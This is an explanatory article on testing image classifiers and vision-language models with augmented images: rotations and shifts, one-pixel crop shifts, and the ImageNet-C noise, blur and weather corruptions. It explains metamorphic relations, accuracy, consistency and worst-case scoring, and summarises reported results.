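# Using data augmentation to generate test images that expose weaknesses in image classifiers

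## How an altered image becomes a test

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all classifiers today are neural networks. Their makers adjust millions of internal numbers until the program returns the right class for most pictures in a large labelled collection, called the training set. They then run the finished classifier on other labelled pictures from the same source and count the right answers.

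Data augmentation means making new pictures out of old ones, for instance by rotating them, adding noise or fog, or redrawing the background with a generative model. People first used it to enlarge training sets. Since about 2017, software testers have also used it to look for errors, by altering pictures that a classifier labels correctly and checking whether it mislabels the altered versions. Mislabelled versions are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether they reveal weaknesses that the ordinary test misses, which depends on what the ordinary test measures.

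### What held-out accuracy measures

A classifier computes one score per class, $f_k(x)$ for picture $x$ and class $k$. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_l e^{f_l(x)}}$$

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses cat, chicken and dog as its classes. For invented scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23, and the prediction $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability, cat. The prediction depends only on the order of the scores, so a slight alteration can change the class of a picture whose top two scores are close, while other pictures can keep their class even when heavily altered. The classifier can only choose among its three classes, so it would label a photograph of a bicycle as a cat, chicken or dog.

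A held-out test set consists of labelled images from the same source as the training images, but not used in training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these images for which $C(x)$ equals the label. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) call this correctness and distinguish it from generalization, which is performance on images from a slightly different source, and robustness, which is how little the output changes under small changes to the input. A classifier can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

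Four collections of images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits from 0 to 9, at 28×28 pixels and without colour.
- SVHN holds digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View, in colour at 32×32 pixels; MLDatasets' *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* lists 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing.
- CIFAR-10, as described by Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing.
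- ImageNet, in the contest version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe, holds photographs in 1,000 classes: about 1.28 million for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers mostly use the validation images as their held-out test set.

Datasets of small images dominate this research. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 studies of methods that choose test images by how much of a network's internal activity they trigger. MNIST appeared in 64 of the studies, CIFAR-10 in 48, ImageNet in 25 and SVHN in 16. Much of this work therefore relies on reading handwritten digits, a task that *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, the paper that introduced SVHN, had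 already described as virtually solved for practical purposes.

Held-out images contain few unusual views because of how people collect them. The ImageNet team typed class names into image search engines, in several languages, and paid people to confirm what each picture showed. They collected the held-out images the same way and split them at random into validation and test sets. A search for "school bus" returns pictures that people chose to take and put online, and few of those show a bus lying on its side. Efros and Torralba noted in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that the Caltech collection is also strongly skewed, in its case toward side views.

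A rare view can have little effect on a classifier's measured accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that one photograph in 500 shows its object overturned. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so there is a 90% chance that a given class has no overturned examples. Across all 1,000 classes there would be about 100 such images, and a classifier that got every one of them wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The training set has at most 1,300 images per class, so it would hold two or three overturned examples of each object, giving the classifier little chance to learn the view.

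That does no harm as long as overturned buses are equally rare where the classifier is used. But the pictures there often differ from the training pictures, which is called distribution shift. In *Is My Dataset Biased?*, Saenko gave the example of a medical classifier receiving images from a new sensor or a new hospital. She argued more broadly that no finite dataset can include every variation in the world, and that measuring progress on data from the training source hides the danger.

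### From training to testing

Augmentation works in training because a mirrored picture of a cat still shows a cat. The program gets a second example without anyone having to collect or label another picture, and it learns that the direction the cat faces does not matter. The gain can be large. Krizhevsky reports that an early network misclassified 18% of the CIFAR-10 test images without augmentation and 11% with it.

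The same alterations can also be used to test a model. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) collected 50 augmentation and generation techniques from papers published between 2020 and 2025, most of which had used them to improve training, and ran them as tests. They tested image search systems rather than classifiers, but the techniques are the same. Geometric techniques, such as rotation, move pixels, while photometric ones, such as brightening, change pixel values. Others add noise, filter the image, or mix several images together.

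The most elaborate techniques use a generative model, a network that produces images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into images while a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training continues until the second network can no longer do so reliably. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list, so changing the numbers slightly produces a slightly different image. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to an image step by step. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image remains, often guided by a text description.

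Augmentation is used both to train classifiers and to test them, which makes the test results harder to interpret. A classifier trained on many rotated pictures will probably handle rotated test pictures better, so a rotation test measures the training recipe as much as the network. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on testing neural networks, published in leading software engineering venues from 2018 to 2022. In 12 of them, the researchers trained their own classifiers without augmentation or did not mention using any. Two used only basic augmentation, and the other 16 used ready-made networks. Routine augmentation during training may therefore have prevented some of the failures reported in these papers.

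### Where the label comes from

An altered image can test a classifier only if its correct label is known. For ImageNet, Russakovsky and colleagues had at least ten people vote on each image in an initial sample from every class, then used those votes to work out how much agreement the rest of the class needed. Confirming that an image shows a Burmese cat might take five voters, while confirming that it shows a cat would take far fewer. A check of 1,500 test images found only five labelling errors, but the process took an enormous amount of work. Making ten altered versions of each validation image would add half a million images to vote on.

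Software engineers had met this difficulty long before. They call whatever decides if an output is right a "test oracle", and many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test such programs. For example, it is hard to check that a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way roads. But the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the one from B to A, so a tester can run the program in both directions. If the lengths differ, the program has a bug, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct length.

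Chen and colleagues also argued that tests a program has passed can still help find faults. In one of their examples, a search program looks for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports position 6, even though a faulty line makes it skip an element. Searching for the neighbours of 25, 18 and 40, exposes the fault. Testing a classifier on altered versions of a picture it classified correctly follows the same reasoning.

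A metamorphic relation is a rule that if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must be related in a certain way too. In classifier testing, a transformation alters a labelled seed image to produce a variant. If the transformation is label-preserving, meaning that the variant still shows the seed's class, the prediction should not change. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), a framework for testing classifiers under combinations of alterations, treats every transformation it applies as a relation of this kind. Other relations allow the output to change in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that marks lesions in a medical image. If someone attaches an extra, independent region to the image, the program should still report everything it found before, and perhaps more.

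Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that an engineer can write a relation once and apply it to any number of inputs, potentially millions, without a single new label. But the relation is only as reliable as the claim that the alteration preserves the label. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests of this kind on language models and inspected 937 apparent failures by hand; around 62% were real. In many of the others, the alteration had changed the meaning of the text, or two differently worded answers were both acceptable. Image classification avoids the wording problem, but an alteration can still change what an image shows, as when a handwritten 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9. De Silva and colleagues say that a transformation must be strong enough to challenge the classifier but weak enough to keep the class. Experiments with people are needed to find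 out how often generated images meet this requirement.

### Three ways to score the answers

Let there be $n$ seeds $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{im}$ be $m$ randomly chosen variants of seed $x_i$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on random variants is the share of variants that receive the seed's label:

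$$A = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[C(x_{ij}) = y_i]$$

Arif and colleagues use a similar method. They fix the transformations and the severity (strength) of each, compute the share of images that the classifier gets right at each setting, and average the results.

Consistency is the share of pairs, each made of a seed and one of its variants, that receive the same prediction:

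$$K = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[C(x_{ij}) = C(x_i)]$$

This formula doesn't use labels, so testers can compute consistency on unlabelled pictures. But consistency doesn't measure whether the shared prediction is correct, so a program that predicts "cat" for every picture scores 100%.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of seeds that the classifier gets right under every variant tried, with the unaltered seed included:

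$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[C(x_i) = y_i]\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[C(x_{ij}) = y_i]$$

One wrong answer makes the whole product zero, so trying more variants can lower $W$ but never raise it. A worst-case figure is therefore of little use without the number of variants tried.

A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A classifier gets 900 of 1,000 seeds right. Testers make ten variants of each of these 900, and the classifier gets 450 of the 9,000 variants wrong.

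| | Failures fall on 300 seeds | Failures fall on 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 9,000 variants | 95% | 95% |
| Consistency over the same pairs | 95% | 95% |
| Average failures per affected seed | 1.5 | 9 |
| Seeds right under everything tried | 600 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 60% | 85% |

Consistency equals accuracy here only because the testers left out the 100 seeds that the classifier had misclassified. If they had altered those too, accuracy over all 10,000 variants could have been anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%, depending on how many of the new variants the classifier labeled correctly. Papers differ in which seeds they include, so two figures for "accuracy under rotation" may not be comparable.

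If 450 failures were scattered at random over the 9,000 variants, they would affect about 361 seeds. Failures on 300 seeds are therefore close to a random spread, while failures on 50 seeds are almost as concentrated as possible.

### Failures and defects

A failure is a wrong prediction on one valid image, meaning one that a person can confidently assign to one of the classifier's classes. A defect is a repeatable condition under which the classifier fails on images it should get right. The defect in the faulty search program was a line of code, but a neural network has no such line, so testers have to describe its defects by the conditions that trigger failures.

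The number of failures a program finds is a poor measure of what it reveals about a classifier. Ghamizi and colleagues observe that any picture a classifier gets wrong has many nearly identical variants that it also gets wrong, so a program can generate many failures without revealing anything new. They judged that 16 of the 30 papers they examined relied on unsuitable measures, and their main example is the raw number of failures. A failure is also unsurprising in itself, since nobody expects a classifier with 90% accuracy to be right every time.

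Sorting the failures by transformation and by seed is more informative. Suppose that in the invented example one of the ten variants of every seed is a rotation by 30 degrees, and that 270 of the 450 failures, spread over 300 seeds, occur on it. The classifier then fails on 30% of the rotated images and about 2% of the rest, so rotation is a good candidate for a defect. If the 450 failures instead fall on only 50 seeds, each transformation can account for at most 50 of them, a failure rate below 6%, and it makes more sense to examine the seeds. They may share a feature, such as a white dog on snow, or their top two scores may have been nearly tied before the images were altered.

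### What would count as finding something new

The claim that altered images find what held-out images miss can mean several things, and the evidence for it comes in different strengths.

A new failing image is the weakest kind of finding. When testers start only with seeds that the classifier gets right, every variant it gets wrong is a new failure, and almost any classifier will get some wrong. Another 1,000 unaltered photographs from the original source would also produce about 100 new failures for the classifier in the example. Variants have the advantage of needing no new labels, but that is different from finding something that ordinary photographs could not reveal.

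Better evidence is a repeatable condition, or a difference between models, that can't be seen in held-out accuracy. Suppose two classifiers both score 90% on the held-out test set, but on foggy variants one scores 80% and the other 50%. The foggy scores give someone choosing a classifier for a traffic camera information that the held-out scores don't. A fair comparison uses the same seeds, the same severity and models with similar training. The foggy scores also have to add information. If they could all be predicted from the held-out scores, they would show that fog lowers accuracy but wouldn't help anyone choose between models.

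Even then, the transformation itself may have caused the error. Fog added by software differs from real fog, and the classifier may be responding to an artifact that no camera would record. For this reason, De Silva and colleagues scored the realism of their altered images, and those made with GANs were among the least realistic.

The strongest evidence of a weakness is the same failure on real photographs. If a classifier does badly on artificial fog, testers photograph the same sorts of object in real fog and in clear air, and check whether it still does worse in fog. This requires collecting and labeling new pictures, which testers avoid when they use altered images. None of the 30 papers that Ghamizi and colleagues examined took even the smaller step of measuring whether the generated images helped to improve a classifier on data from a source other than its own.

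## Rotated and shifted images

A photograph taken with a slightly crooked camera still shows the same object, so few people would dispute that small rotations and shifts preserve the label. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used them to test three classifiers that were close to the best of their time: a small convolutional network for MNIST and two residual networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across the picture, and a residual network is a deep network with shortcuts between its layers. All three classifiers got far more pictures wrong when the testers could choose how to rotate and shift them.

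### 775 variants of each picture

Three numbers define a variant: an angle $\theta$, a horizontal shift $\delta u$ and a vertical shift $\delta v$. The program measures positions from the centre of the picture and moves the pixel at $(u, v)$ to a new position $(u', v')$, where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

When a program rotates an ImageNet picture 299 pixels wide by 30 degrees and then shifts it horizontally by 24 pixels, a pixel at (100, 0), measured from the centre, moves to (110.6, 50). Pixel positions are whole numbers, so the program blends the colours of neighbouring pixels. The corner pixel at (149, 149) would land at (78.5, 203.5), outside the frame, so it disappears. The rotation also leaves empty wedges in the frame, which the program paints black.

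To keep the variants looking like their seeds, Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees either way and shifts to about 10% of the image width (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). Within these limits they took 5 evenly spaced values for each of the horizontal and vertical shifts and 31 angles, 2 degrees apart. This gives each seed 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 variants, including the unaltered seed.

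They compared four ways of choosing a variant:

- **Random choice** draws one angle and one pair of shifts.
- **Worst-of-k** draws k random variants and keeps the one the classifier handles worst. They used k = 10.
- **Grid search** tries all 775.
- **Gradient search** starts from a random variant and works out which small change in angle and shifts would most increase the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct class less probability. It makes that change and repeats, 200 times in all.

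| Accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images, unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random variant | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient search is the standard tool for finding tiny pixel changes that fool a classifier, and it works very well for that. For rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, 200 steps of it did about as well as a single random draw. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few pictures to find out why. The plots had many low peaks, and a search that only climbs stops at the first one it reaches. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but wide flat areas, where there is no slope to follow. Earlier researchers had found that when every pixel can change separately, the peaks tend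 to be about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches. It matters a great deal when only the angle and the two shifts can vary, but with so few parameters an exhaustive search is practical.

The angles that fool a network do not form one continuous range. A classifier may get an image wrong at 8 degrees, right at 14 and wrong again at 20, so a tester who tries only the largest angle will miss failures. But a finer grid finds few additional failures. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) used the same 775 variants, then tried 7,500 for some networks and found only slightly lower accuracy.

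The 2.8% figure means that nearly every CIFAR-10 picture has at least one variant among the 775 that the network gets wrong. The network still classifies 61% of randomly altered pictures correctly. For most pictures only a few variants fail, although for a sizeable minority a fifth or more do. The failures also cluster on particular original images. On ImageNet, 48% of photographs were classified correctly in all ten random variants, whereas only about 1% would have been if every variant of every photograph had the same independent 63% chance of a right answer.

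On CIFAR-10, accuracy under random alterations is better evidence of a defect than worst-case accuracy. A small random tilt and shift is a repeatable condition in the sense used earlier, and it lowers accuracy by 32 percentage points. On MNIST, a random alteration lowers accuracy by only 5 points, and the fall to 26% comes mostly from uncommon combinations of rotation and shift that a search has to find. Rotation lowers accuracy more than shifting does. Worst-case accuracy with shifts alone was 66% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet, compared with 25% and 45% with rotations alone.

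### What training on rotated images repairs

The obvious fix is to randomly rotate and shift the training images as well. On MNIST, this nearly solved the problem, raising worst-case accuracy from 26% to 96%. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy rose from 3% to 59%. On ImageNet, it rose only from 31% to 33%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76% to 66%. The ImageNet network did better on randomly altered photographs (69%) than on unaltered ones. Almost all of its training images had black corners, which may be why it did worse on photographs without them.

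Engstrom and colleagues then used worst-of-10 for training, drawing ten variants of each picture and training on the one with the highest loss. Training took roughly six times as long, but worst-case accuracy reached 97% on MNIST, 69% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet network lost no accuracy on unaltered photographs.

That leaves two ImageNet networks of the same design that score 76.0% and 76.1% on held-out images, and 31% and 53% in the worst case. Anyone choosing between them by held-out accuracy would be tossing a coin. One could object that the researchers put the difference there themselves, by training one of the networks on rotated pictures. Yang and colleagues have a case without that problem. They trained several network designs on SVHN, the house-number digits, using ordinary augmentation without rotations:

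| Network | Held-out accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual network | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Equivariant transformer network | 95.5% | 13.2% |
| Spatial transformer network | 95.6% | 36.7% |

The two transformer networks have a built-in component meant to handle rotated images. It helped one of them somewhat and the other not at all, which their developers could not have learned from the held-out scores. After Yang and colleagues added random rotations to the training, all three networks scored between 79% and 84%.

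They improved further on worst-of-10 training by adding a penalty whenever the network's output for a variant differed from its output for the seed. This raised worst-case accuracy from 71% to 77% on CIFAR-10 and from 90% to 93% on SVHN. They chose the strength of the penalty using worst-case accuracy on the test images, so these gains are probably slightly overstated. The worst-of-10 networks also did slightly better on unaltered SVHN pictures, because real house numbers are often crooked and training on tilted digits helps the network read them. There was no such benefit on CIFAR-10.

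Engstrom and colleagues also tried voting, in which the classifier labels several random variants of a picture and returns the most common answer. Voting lowered the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 26% to 19%. Combined with worst-of-10 training, it gave the best results they reported, with accuracies of 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Even then, at least one combination of rotation and shift within the limits caused an error on about a quarter of the ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly when unaltered.

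The results for the repaired networks also show that digits usually stay readable when tilted by 30 degrees and pushed partly out of the frame. A network can classify 98% of MNIST digits correctly under every one of the 775 variants, so unreadable images cannot explain the original accuracy of 26%. The ImageNet evidence is weaker, because 56% is only a lower bound on the share of photographs that remain recognisable under every variant.

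Results from two more of their networks show how much the score depends on training. Standard ImageNet training includes random cropping, which shifts the object within the image. Without it, held-out accuracy fell by 5 points, but worst-case accuracy fell from 31% to 17%. Training an MNIST network to withstand tiny pixel changes did not protect it against rotation and shift, where it scored 1%, lower than the ordinary network.

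### Whether black borders cause the failures

Rotating an image digitally cuts off its corners and leaves black wedges in their place, which doesn't happen when a camera is tilted. The networks may have failed because of the missing content or the black wedges rather than the rotation.

To test the first possibility, Engstrom and colleagues added a black margin around every image before rotating or shifting it, to prevent cropping, and trained the networks on images with the same margin. Worst-case accuracy was 7% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is half the accuracy with cropping, so lost content does not explain the failures.

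One experiment filled the gaps left by rotating and shifting with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still failed without black corners. It classified 5% of images correctly in the worst case, compared with 8% with black filling in the same series of runs.

But the filling does matter when a network is trained on one kind and tested on the other. A network trained on rotated pictures with black corners had a worst-case accuracy of 60% on black-cornered variants but only 41% on mirrored ones. One trained with mirrored corners reached 54% on mirrored variants and 41% on black ones, and one trained on both kinds reached 57% on black and 53% on mirrored. Part of the apparent gain in handling rotation therefore came from learning to handle one kind of corner, which doesn't help with real photographs. A tester who uses the same filling as the training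 program will overestimate the improvement.

### Shifting the crop window by one pixel

Filling the gaps at the edges of a rotated image with reflections looks no more natural than leaving black wedges. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found a way to shift a photograph without filling gaps or blending colours. Classifiers usually receive a 224×224 crop from the middle of a 256×256 picture. If the crop window moves one pixel to the right, it loses a column of real pixels on the left and gains one on the right, much as when a camera turns very slightly. Shifman and Weiss used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside every possible crop, so the label stays correct.

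For each shift, Shifman and Weiss recorded the predicted class and the network's internal representation, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it picks a class. Other programs often use this list directly, for instance to find similar pictures. To test whether a shift changed the list enough to matter, they used the list to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether the shifted photograph led to a different match than the original.

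The table shows the share of photographs for which the result changed. DINOv2 was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and OpenCLIP on two billion captioned images. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. AFC is a convolutional network redesigned so that cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side reappear on the other, cannot change its prediction.

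| Network | Nearest neighbour changes, worst one-pixel shift | Class changes, worst one-pixel shift | Class changes, random one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.7% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 34.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 43.0% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 37.6% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| AFC | 10.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

In the worst case over the possible one-pixel shifts, the predicted class changed for about 7% of photographs with DINOv2 and 15% with OpenCLIP. The figure people tend to repeat from this work, about 40%, is the share of images whose nearest neighbour changed. All 1,300 candidates belong to the photograph's own class, so the look-up only replaces, for example, one golf ball with another. Among so many similar pictures, the best two matches are often nearly tied, and a tiny change in the representation can reverse their order. This matters for an image search program,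 which shows the user the matching picture, but much less for a classifier.

Shifman and Weiss compared each prediction with the one for the unshifted photograph, not with the true label, so even the class figures are not error rates. Part of the gap between OpenCLIP and DINOv2 may also come from the method. They measured DINOv2's accuracy with a trained final layer and OpenCLIP's by looking up similar labelled pictures, which gave OpenCLIP a lower starting accuracy (69% against 84%).

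Even with those caveats, these are the clearest failures in this line of work, because a person could hardly tell the two crops apart. For one photograph of a golf ball, DINOv2's probability for the correct class varied widely as the window moved a few pixels. Larger shifts changed the predicted class more often. When the window could move up to nine pixels, the class changed for 16% of photographs with DINOv2 and 35% with OpenCLIP.

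The cause is how the networks are built. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points to the steps where a convolutional network shrinks the image by keeping only some positions, because a one-pixel shift changes which positions are kept. Vision transformers, such as DINOv2, instead cut the image into square patches, and a shift changes the contents of every patch. More training data reduces the effect but evidently does not remove it, since DINOv2 was no steadier than ConvNeXt-L, which was trained on far fewer images.

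Shifman and Weiss proposed a repair that needs no retraining. Their program gives every smaller crop within the picture a score according to a fixed formula, and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If the picture moves by a pixel, the same crop usually wins again, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels as before. The method can fail only when the winning crop lies near the edge of the picture. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, then for pictures of $n \times n$ pixels, crops of $k \times k$ and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the chance that no shift changes the answer is at least

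$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $n = 224$, $k = 140$ and $\Delta = 1$, the guarantee is $(83/87)^2$, or 91%. In practice DINOv2 did better, keeping the same class for 98.8% of photographs and the same nearest neighbour for 95.1%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, because the classifier sees less of each picture. For nine-pixel shifts the guarantee drops to 42%.

### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

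The studies from 2025 and 2026 do not rerun the 775-variant grid on newer classifiers, so it is hard to say how far worst-case accuracy under rotation has improved. The comparison is closer for shifts. Michaeli and Soudry moved ImageNet pictures by up to six pixels in each direction, with pixels wrapping around the edges. The accuracy of XCiT-Small, a transformer, fell from 82.0% on unaltered pictures to 70.9% in the worst case. They then rebuilt the network so that its downsampling steps lose less information about position, and it scored 81.8% on unaltered pictures and 81.3% in the worst case. When they moved the crop window instead, the rebuilt network lost the least accuracy and a plain vision transformer lost the most. The weakness can therefore be fixed, but training took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same eight processors.

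Large rotations still reduce DINOv2's performance. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested a small program that used DINOv2's representations to mark which pixels belong to which object. Its score, which measures the overlap with the correct outlines, was 0.762 on unaltered pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A quarter turn is much larger than 30 degrees, and outlining objects is harder than naming them, but the rotation lowered the score far more than the shift did.

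Many people now classify pictures by asking a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and replies in text. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, on 560 photographs with short questions. The study shifted the pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, and rotated them by 30 degrees on an enlarged canvas so that nothing was cut off. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the pictures, and at least one of the two rotations did so for 15%. Gemini's figures were 17% and 16%.

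Not all of these changes are failures, because rotating an image can change the correct answer. For example, whether a squirrel is climbing up depends on which way up the picture is. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to separate the questions that depend on orientation from those that don't. Answers to the questions that don't depend on orientation changed less often, but a considerable number still did. They also found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, answered 79% of all questions correctly, and 88% of those on which none of the image alterations changed its answer. A tester can thus use altered pictures to find answers that are more likely to be wrong, without labels.

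A changed answer can also be an improvement. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, counted the changes in both directions for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about pictures:

| | Altered pictures | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 27,944 | 694 | 618 | 0.3 points |
| Rotation | 6,986 | 390 | 262 | 1.8 points |

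Average accuracy hardly changes under shifts, yet 17% of the pictures had at least one shift that changed the answer. This suggests that many of the model's answers, right and wrong alike, are close to a guess. Larger models were not more consistent. When Wani and colleagues moved from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 12-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 47% to 53%, but the share of pictures with at least one changed answer also rose, from 47% to 67%. Those shares include answers that changed when text was pasted over the picture, the most disruptive alteration they tried.

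*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if one picture could be a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2, the newest model in these tests, was right for 99.5% of the pairs of photographs and 92% of the pairs of sketches, all turned by multiples of 90 degrees. For handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10 to 90 degrees, it was right for 76% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93%, 87% and 77% on the same three kinds of image. This task differs from classification because the model compares two pictures instead of naming what one of them shows. A model can match photographs by recognising the same dog in both, but it can match unfamiliar letters only by their shape.

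## Noise, blur and weather: the ImageNet-C benchmark

Rotating or shifting a photograph keeps most of what it shows, whereas noise, blur and fog remove part of it. Ordinary cameras produce noisy, blurred and foggy pictures every day. Researchers knew that classifiers did badly on them, but each team chose its own noise or blur for testing. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) proposed a fixed set of degraded images, ImageNet-C, partly to prevent researchers from picking only the corruptions that suited their own networks.

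### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

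This gives 75 variants of each of the 50,000 images, or 3.75 million test images.

For Gaussian noise, the program adds a separate random number to every colour value in the picture:

$$v' = v + \sigma z$$

Here $v$ is the original value on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), $z$ is a random draw from the standard bell curve, and $\sigma$ grows with the severity. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a value of 0.5 ends up between 0.3 and 0.7 about two-thirds of the time. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, as errors in stored data can. Glass blur swaps pixels with close neighbours.

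Fog takes more work to simulate. To make a new fog pattern for each picture, the program gives random densities to the four corners of a square, sets the centre to their average plus a random amount, and does the same for the middle of each side. It then repeats the procedure inside the smaller squares, with smaller random amounts, until every pixel has a density. The program has no information about distance, so it adds as much fog to a near tree as to a distant one, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more.

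*SwordBench* (2026) uses ImageNet-C to test methods of editing a network's internal representations. It leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the corruption often hides the object.

A smaller set, CIFAR-10-C, consists of CIFAR-10 test images with the same 15 corruptions. It is popular because it takes little compute to use, but Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), that results on 32×32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

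### Scores relative to AlexNet

Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $B_{s,c}$ the error rate of AlexNet on the same images. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} B_{s,c}}$$

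The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier that makes few errors on clean images will usually make fewer on corrupted ones too. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\mathrm{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (B_{s,c} - B_{\mathrm{clean}})}$$

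Suppose a new classifier gets 20% of clean images wrong, and 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50% of foggy ones as the fog thickens. The baseline gets 40% of clean images wrong, and 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70% of foggy ones. The foggy error rates sum to 200 for the new classifier and 300 for the baseline, so the new classifier's corruption error is 67%. But its lead in fog is the same 20 points it had on clean images. Fog adds 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 points to the error of both, so the relative corruption error is 100%.

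Something close to this had happened to real networks:

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
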